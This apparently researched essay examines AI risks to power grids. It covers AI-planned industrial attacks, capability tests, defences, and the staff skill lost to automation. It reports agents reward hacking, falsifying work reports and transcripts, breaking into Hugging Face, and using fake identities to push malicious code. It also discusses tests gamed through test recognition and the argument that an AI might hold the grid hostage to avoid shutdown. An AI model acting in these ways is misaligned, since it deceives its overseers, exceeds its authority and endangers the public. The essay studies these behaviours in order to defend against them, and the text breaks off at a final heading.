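If attackers mainly lack knowledge, AI could supply it. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026, Axios) reports that the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%.

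The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete plan. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the ability or refused to help. The models only wrote plans, and carrying one out means coping with equipment that differs from the drawings and with staff who may notice. However, the researchers used a fairly simple setup, and Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told reporters that a better one could have improved the results.

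The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out attacks on simulated networks. One simulation is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models released up to February 2026 completed at most 1.4 steps on average, according to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. By May, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all seven steps in three of ten tries, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.

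In December, the AI Security Institute reported results from a harder simulation called Zero Energy, which it spent five months designing and building with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
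| Industrial control system | Seven models released from August 2024 to February 2026 | None (best run: 3 of 7 steps) |
| Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Hardened company (Zero Energy) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Hardened company (Zero Energy) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
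| Hardened company (Zero Energy) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve successes in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck. If the runs were independent, AISI could be 95% confident that the model's true success rate on that network was above about 78%.

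It is less clear what the result means for a power company. Despite its name, Zero Energy is a simulated office network, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An intruder who takes over a utility's office network still has to reach the OT network and understand the equipment there. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

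Defenders, which Zero Energy lacked, could make a large difference. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks but only 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents defended them. These figures can't simply be applied to Zero Energy, because the experiment used different models and small networks, with at most 30 machines in the scenarios of known size. They do suggest that adding defenders could greatly lower a perfect score.

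AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't show what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguards may only delay public access to similar capabilities, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, though it cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps as quickly. In the Frenos tests, the strongest foreign open-weight model planned successful attacks in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest American one in 5.2%.

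Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the most difficult category. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI says its results support that rating. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

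Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that intruders used Claude and GPT models to help plan and carry out an attack on a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. The intruders badly compromised the utility's office network and then tried to attack its operational technology (OT). That attempt fell well short of shutting off water, but the models they used are now old.

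*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. For now, AI seems to be making familiar attacks faster and cheaper more than it is producing novel ones. That still puts utilities at risk, because many have put off fixing old equipment when an upgrade could interrupt supply. Sabin also notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt them.

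### AI for defence

The same abilities help people find and repair weaknesses. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The US Energy Department uses AI to find vulnerabilities in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on each other, according to *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (Federal News Network, 2026).

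When a defender finds a flaw before attackers do, the utility can prevent them from using it by installing a fix. Installing fixes is harder on a grid than in an office because it may require an outage and testing. If AI shortens the time attackers need to find a flaw from months to days, but a utility still installs fixes once a year, AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports another reason to think that attackers benefit more, given by Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. Attackers can tell at once whether an attack worked, and they lose little if it fails. Defenders act on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each defensive action, and says that AI defence is not yet ready to be relied on.

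An agent that can repair a utility's software without approval has broad access, so an attacker who took it over could do a lot of harm. The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield programme would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The NCSC's framework for judging when to automate considers an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those measures, an agent is well suited to scanning a copy of a relay's software but very poorly suited to changing the settings of 500 relays at once.

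### Simple attacks still work

Attackers can disrupt a power grid without AI or computers. In early September 2026, saboteurs caused two short circuits on extra-high-voltage lines near the Jänschwalde power station in eastern Germany, which took one generating unit offline temporarily. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne shut down five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). Investigators had not established who was responsible or whether the two attacks were connected.

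The Cologne attack removed more generation than any of the four cyberattacks described above, but the wider electricity supply remained stable. Grid operators in continental Europe keep fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. The attack removed more than that, though the units may not all have stopped at the same moment.

The threat of physical sabotage is a fair reason not to spend too much on defending against exotic attacks on AI. A utility with a weak fence around a vital substation should probably fix the fence first. But a saboteur has to travel to each substation and risks arrest there, so the effort and risk grow with the number of targets. Someone who controlled an autonomous maintainer shared by hundreds of sites could reach all of them with little more effort and risk than reaching one. Spare capacity protected Germany against two local attacks, but it would be much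 less useful against an attack on hundreds of sites.

### Standard defences

Most known attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, so familiar defences are still the place to start. *AI-Generated Scripts Eliminate the Expertise Barrier for Attacking Industrial Control Systems* (Callahan, 2026) reports that a CISA advisory confirmed in August 2026 that attackers had used AI-generated scripts against industrial systems, and that the advisory recommended only conventional measures.

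Network separation stops an intruder in one part of a company's network from reaching the rest. Engineers usually arrange industrial networks in levels, from sensors and motors at the bottom, through controllers and control rooms, to office computers at the top. Firewalls between the levels allow only the traffic the work requires. For stronger protection, a utility can install a one-way hardware link that lets measurements out and nothing back in.

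A one-way link suits an inspection tool that only needs data, but it makes remote control impossible. An agent that reads emails in the office and operates breakers in a substation needs a connection through every level. Attackers could then use the agent to cross the barriers meant to stop them. The safest design uses separate systems for the two jobs and has a person, or simple software with fixed rules, pass approved work orders between them.

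Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access that its current job needs. A maintainer might receive permission to operate one named breaker for two hours, after which the permission expires automatically. Stolen credentials would then be much less useful to an attacker, which matters because every successful move by an attacker from one machine to another in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* relied on credentials. But somebody has to issue the permissions. The limit gives no protection if an agent can issue its own, and little protection if tired staff approve every request.

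A supplier can sign each update with a secret key, which lets the machine reject any file that came from someone else or was altered after signing. For a learned system, the supplier should sign prompts, alarm thresholds and the model's parameters as well as the program. But a valid signature doesn't prove that a file is safe. The malicious SolarWinds update had one because the intruders inserted their code before the company signed it. A utility therefore still needs to test updates and release them in stages.

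The last defence is protection that works without the network. A relay that measures current locally can disconnect a short circuit even if an attacker controls every computer in the head office. A utility can prevent an attacker from remotely changing the settings on thousands of these relays by requiring someone to turn a physical key at the substation before any change. But this would also prevent an autonomous maintainer from correcting the settings remotely, and remote correction is one of the main savings it offers.

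Relays also don't respond when a healthy breaker opens on command, because there is no fault to detect. To limit the damage from such commands, a utility could install a separate device that caps how many breakers the maintainer can open in an hour and that the maintainer cannot adjust. A limit of two might be plenty for routine repairs but far too low in a storm, when operators may need to isolate dozens of damaged lines quickly. Someone would need the authority to lift the limit, preferably from a control room that doesn't rely on the maintainer's network.

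## Whether a maintainer might cause disruption of its own accord

A cap on how many breakers a maintainer can open would also limit a maintainer that no attacker has compromised. Whether a utility needs that protection depends on two claims that people often conflate. The modest claim is that an agent trained to score well will sometimes satisfy the measure without achieving its purpose, for example by closing work orders without doing the work. Plenty of evidence supports this. The strong claim is that an agent with aims of its own could use control of a lifeline system as leverage over people. This would require several things to be true at once, and the evidence covers only some of them.

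### Scoring well without doing the work

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores the agent's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent finds a way to raise its score without doing what the task was for.

Suppose a utility gives an agent 1 point for every relay test it records as complete. The agent can honestly test 90% of the relays, but a stuck switch or missing drawing prevents it from testing the rest. It could instead write a plausible report of a test it never ran. Auditors re-test a fraction *a* of the relays and catch every false report among them. Each false report they catch scores −1 instead of 1, so a false report earns 1 − 2*a* on average.

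Honest testing scores 0.9, which is higher than the expected score for lying once auditors re-test more than 5% of the relays. But if the agent knows it can't test a relay, honesty scores zero, and lying has a higher expected score until the audit rate reaches 50%. If the utility gave half a point for an honest report of failure, auditors would need to re-test only 25% of the relays to remove the advantage of lying.

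Real agents don't necessarily do this arithmetic, and training is more complicated. Still, the example shows why agents are especially likely to cheat on impossible jobs, which played a part in both of the worst agent incidents of 2026. It also suggests an easy precaution: making sure an agent loses little by admitting that it couldn't finish.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

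| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes crossing a boundary as well as fooling the scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. An agent that had to clear an overloaded power line could similarly disconnect the customers who depend on that line.

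The choice of model matters a great deal. An agent that falsified 0.8% of 10,000 relay tests would leave 80 relays with a record of a test that never happened, and one that falsified 62.8% would leave 6,280. These numbers are not forecasts, because the scenarios were not maintenance jobs, and an agent may have less reason to cheat on a routine job. The average can also be low even if cheating is common in one kind of work. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%, but a utility whose work resembled that one scenario would see far more cheating than that.

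Telling agents not to cheat helps but isn't enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from looking up answers online towards probing the test's infrastructure. If a utility bans one shortcut, its agents may therefore take another, possibly one its auditors know less about.

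### Agents that leave safety to each other

A utility will probably divide a large job among several agents. *Worse Together*, discussed earlier, found that such teams can waste shared resources. Teams can also be less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model, using five Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and at the stated prices, catching the required 27 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment measured which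 one the agents gave up.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that would avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on one task, therefore do not reliably predict how a team will do on a different task.

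Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first described in human bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because the link was much weaker for the news recommender and the researchers used another Claude model to classify what the agents had done.

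It closely fits the earlier substation example, where nobody checked that the breaker would open. If separate agents handled the relay, the wiring and the breaker, each could truthfully report its part as finished.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. In maintenance, the lead might be responsible for making sure the breaker trips during a simulated fault. But this authority gives the lead broader access than any of the agents it supervises. A utility could narrow that access by letting the lead block a job or reopen a work order but not operate equipment.

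Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated as well. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents were also given a new problem without being shown any teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

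Maintenance agents would have good reason to read old work orders, since these show how others solved similar problems. One false report could then become an example for the whole fleet. When auditors find a false report, they should probably keep a copy for investigators and remove it from the records that agents can read, since marking it "rejected" would not be enough.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

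In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

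The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. METR concludes that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying to get around.

Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. Their participation was therefore misconduct rather than error under the rule given earlier. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

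For a utility, the most worrying detail may be that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A maintainer's log is the main way to tell an error from an attack or from misconduct, so the maintainer must not be able to write to the only copy. METR's numbers are approximate because the investigators had more material than they could read and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

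### The AI Security Institute's incident

Later the same month, agents in one of AISI's tests took actions against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

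The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against cyber misuse. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But in other runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to finish legitimately.

It was unclear at first whether the model had understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the events in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

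Newer models did better in these replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have been better at recognising a test. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a utility cannot learn much from the results about what it will do in a substation. The utility could check for this by planting faults with known answers among a maintainer's ordinary jobs, making sure that neither the paperwork nor the equipment reveals the test.

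An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during tests. The instructions said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A grid agent could make the same mistake if it practised on a simulated substation and someone then connected it to a real one that looked identical.

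Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins, but it isn't evidence about false reports, because the search looked for signs of internet access.

### Evidence from outside tests

None of the incidents above involved a working utility. They all happened while developers or evaluators were testing models, mostly on cybersecurity tasks that reward finding a way around obstacles.

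Agents misbehave in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users, of which 622 concern destructive actions. An AI classifier rated 121 of the reports severe and about four-fifths negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how common misconduct is. It is also organised by type of misbehaviour, not by industry, so it is hard to search for cases at utilities. A utility could easily miss a case of its own, since a false report of a relay test looks like a true one until the relay has to act.

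### The argument that control of the grid is leverage

The claim that a maintainer might cause disruption of its own accord starts from Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both are useful for most goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Neither argument depends on the system being malicious or conscious.

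Applied to the grid, the argument has four premises:

1. One AI system, or many copies of it, can operate enough equipment to cause an outage that people can't quickly reverse.
2. The copies share an aim or can coordinate, so they act together.
3. People depend on the supply so heavily that they would give something up to keep it.
4. The system has an aim that a threat would serve, such as avoiding replacement.

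No maintainer seems to have access on that scale yet. The robots described earlier mostly inspect equipment or work under supervision, and GridMind has no connection to breakers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations won't hand consequential decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A careful utility would proceed this way, but doing so gives less protection if a model can recognise a trial, or if the utility grants access in small steps without anyone tracking the total. Still, access is the premise that utilities control most directly, because a maintainer can't open a breaker it has no means of operating.

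The evidence is strongest for coordination. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents divided up work through a channel that nobody had given them. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left. But *Worse Together* found that larger teams were often passive, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents neglected problems outside their own part of the job. A plausible explanation for the difference is that agents cooperate well when they all face the same obstacle. A fleet of maintainers might face such an obstacle if, for example, a faulty program stopped every copy from closing its work orders.

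The 2003 blackout showed how much people depend on electricity. Whether a threat to cut the power would work depends on how long people would have to do without it. A utility would have little reason to negotiate if it could restore most of the supply by hand in six hours, but it might if that took six weeks.

Motive is the weakest part of the argument that a maintainer might cause disruption of its own accord. In the published incidents, agents went to great lengths to complete a task or pass a test, which is different from wanting lasting power. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the human drive to dominate came from evolution, and that machines have no such history. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligence brings ambition, but it doesn't fully answer Russell's example of a robot that resists being switched off only because it couldn't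 then fetch the coffee. The Hugging Face agents seem closer to Russell's example, since breaking into another company helped them pursue an unrelated goal.

There is also some evidence that minor misconduct can lead to worse. InternetUA describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This links the modest claim to the strong one, though worse misbehaviour in an experiment falls far short of a plan to hold a grid hostage.

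The argument depends on all four premises, so one way to estimate its probability is to give each premise a probability and multiply. Joe Carlsmith did this for a broader argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which first put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and later at more than 10%. For the grid, multiplying would be misleading if it treated the premises as independent. A utility that gives one model access to every substation will probably also employ fewer people who can work the equipment, so the first and third premises are likely to be true together.

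### What a threat would cost the system making it

AI runs on electricity, so a system that blacked out a region might switch itself off. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI would destroy a grid it still needed, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would threaten a limited outage. Data centres have backup generators, copies of a model can run on another grid, and an outage can be confined to one city. An AI might also make a threat it would prefer not to carry out, as human extortionists do.

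Generators need fuel and spare parts, and humanoid robots that still struggle to screw in a light bulb can't keep a power station running. An AI that depends on people to maintain its power supply gives them leverage over it. However, software can open breakers without robots, so clumsy robots limit how well an AI could manage without people more than they limit the damage it could do.

People can also take back control of equipment. Crews in Ukraine did so in 2015, partly by driving to substations and closing breakers manually. This may be the best response, as long as the breakers still work by hand and enough people know how to use them. Automation may erode that skill.

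METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* supports the sceptics on another point. Some of its incidents come close to what an agent would need to start running without its owner's permission, but keeping such an operation going against a determined effort to shut it down appears "well beyond" the abilities that METR has observed. An agent would need that ability to gain leverage over a utility, because its threats would carry no weight if the utility could disconnect it. Abilities have been improving quickly, so this finding needs to be rechecked regularly.

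Models' behaviour in tests may not carry over to a utility at all. Misbehaviour could be rarer there, since most relay tests can be completed, most jobs are routine, and a commercial product would have its safeguards on. It could also be more common, since a real fleet would run far more often than any test, for years, under time pressure and with equipment that doesn't match the drawings. At present there is good reason to expect some models to file false reports and overstep limits, but little direct evidence that any would try extortion.

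### Treating the maintainer as an insider

A utility can decide what a maintainer may do without first settling the question of its motives. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced models as insider risks. The reasoning is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes, and an attacker can compromise it. Companies already handle powerful employees by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges and recording what they do.

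Nadella's central idea is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". For a maintainer, the model could request that a breaker be opened, but a separate system that it can't alter would approve or block the command. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella added in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. If 500 copies of a model share one account, a utility can't tell which copy opened a breaker, and it can't withdraw that copy's access without cutting off the others.

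Evidence of finished work should also come from outside the maintainer. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, writes that no model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence for judging it. In the relay example, the work order would close only after a separate recorder had logged the artificial fault, the trip signal and the breaker opening, even if the agent had already reported the work as finished. This would stop most false reports, whatever their cause, and would also have caught the open test switch.

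The emergency brake, which would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task, is the proposal that needs the most adapting. Stopping halfway through office work usually causes a delay, but on a grid it might leave a robot's arm beside a live conductor, or a line out of service with its earthing connections still attached. Engineers would need to work out safe stopping points for each job in advance, and someone would have to be able to finish the job from any of them. Otherwise, supervisors may hesitate to use the brake when they most need it.

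The comparison with employees is imperfect. A dishonest technician can be at only one substation at a time and risks exposure by recruiting others. Copies of a model may all have the same flaw from the first day, so a utility should limit what the whole fleet can do as well as what each agent can, since ten agents permitted to open two breakers each can open twenty. A utility also can't consult a model's past employers or deter it with the threat of prison, but it can test the model thousands of times before deploying it, far more than it could test an employee.

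Nadella has a commercial interest here, since Microsoft sells software for managing AI agents. The controls are still sensible for a maintainer, because they work in much the same way against a mistaken agent, a hijacked one and one that is gaming its score. They slow a utility down somewhat, and the delay will be greatest after a storm, when hundreds of requests to operate breakers arrive at once and each needs an answer.

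## Whether people could still run and restore the system

A utility that distrusts the autonomous system maintaining its infrastructure can disconnect it, but then needs enough people who still know how to do the system's work, and equipment they can still operate by hand.

### How dependence builds

A utility can come to depend on an autonomous system without anyone deciding that it should. The system takes over routine work because it does that work well. Technicians then have less to do, so the utility stops replacing those who retire.

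Suppose 20 relay technicians diagnose 1,000 faults a year, 50 of them difficult. Each technician handles 50 faults, including two or three difficult ones. A learned system then takes over the 950 ordinary faults, and some years later the utility employs only five technicians. Each now handles 10 difficult faults a year, four times as many as before, so the five may become excellent specialists. But trainees no longer have ordinary faults to learn from, and if 40 substations fail in one night, the utility has only five technicians to respond.

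If only the autonomous system uses the drawings, the utility has little reason to print them or correct the labels on its cabinets. It may also save money by buying new equipment without manual controls. After that, hiring more people won't be enough to restore manual operation.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why the people who remain may struggle. It is mainly about process industries such as chemicals, where designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to operators. That usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

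Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and keeps correcting. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn it, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

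Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Having them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

For a utility, Bainbridge's most worrying point is that the first people to supervise an automated plant learned by running it manually, but their successors will not have that experience. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

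### Measured loss of skill

Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments and ran none for the paper. More recent studies have measured some of these effects, though not on power grids.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics started using AI to spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period, since the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

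Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), is more relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

An older study of airline pilots, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), had more encouraging results. Sixteen pilots flew a simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

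If the same pattern holds on a grid, line workers may keep their skill with tools longer than control-room operators keep their sense of which line to energise next. Inspectors may be the most likely to lose skill, because looking for a cracked insulator in hundreds of photographs is much like looking for a growth on a screen. These are only analogies, and there seems to be no published measurement of skill loss among line crews or grid operators who work with AI.

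### New York's inquiry

Regulators don't yet know how dependent utilities have become on AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. Despite the headline, the order opened an inquiry and reported no audit results.

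The commission listed risks including hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", and acknowledged that the extent of AI use "remains unclear". The first inventories were due within 60 days, by mid-November, and utilities must then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Utilities must also say whether each use relies on generative AI or older kinds of machine learning.

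This is a sensible start, but a list of uses does not show how much a utility depends on each one. Software that answers customers' questions and software that decides which lines to repair first would each count as one entry. The commission would learn more if it also asked how long a utility could do each job without the software, and when its staff last tried to.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, illustrates why a utility might come to depend on AI. Its finance chief, Tami Wilson, said in September that it wanted to "automate the routine" while leaving accountability with people, Utility Dive reports. According to Wilson, a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and a shortfall on a freezing day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. A better forecast would therefore pay for itself quickly, but after a few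 years of using it, staff may be less able to plan a winter day without it. Santee Cooper declined to say which processes its AI agents would carry out on their own.

### How a black start works

The hardest test of people's skills is a black start, which means restarting a grid after a total blackout without power from other grids. Most operators never do one outside a simulator.

Operators first work out what still functions and open breakers across the dead network, so that the first power they generate doesn't flow into thousands of homes at once. Meanwhile, control rooms and substations run on batteries or small generators, and many have their own communication links. An AI service in a distant data centre may still have electricity, but the public networks that connect it to the utility can fail within hours. Even if the connection keeps working, the grid will be in a state that appears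 rarely or never in the model's training data.

Next, a power station has to start without power from the grid. Most can't, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity before the generator can produce any. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator can supply the little power needed to open the gates. Staff or simple controls on site can start the plant without AI.

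Operators then energise a path of lines from that plant to a larger one that can't start alone. A long line carrying little power tends to push the voltage up, sometimes so far that relays disconnect the line and the operators have to try again.

As more generators start, operators connect customers in blocks. Each block slows the generators briefly, and one that is too large can trip them and undo hours of work. A common rule limits a block to about 5% of the generating capacity already running. A block's demand is hard to predict because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start together.

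Under that rule, a data centre that drew 100 megawatts at once could not reconnect until 2,000 megawatts of generation were running. It could return in smaller steps, but hospitals, water pumps and other power stations would usually come first. Until then, its own generators must power its cooling as well as its computers, because servers without cooling can overheat within minutes. If the cooling uses mains water, the data centre also needs the water company's pumps to be working.

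By this stage there may be several separate "islands" of working grid, and the last task is to join them. Before closing a breaker between two islands, operators match the islands' frequencies, voltages and the timing of their alternating current. A poor match can damage generators, so a local device usually prevents the breaker from closing until the match is close enough.

A model running on a computer in the control room would avoid most of the problems with power and communications, because it could share the room's backup power supply. Robots would still need somewhere to recharge.

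### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

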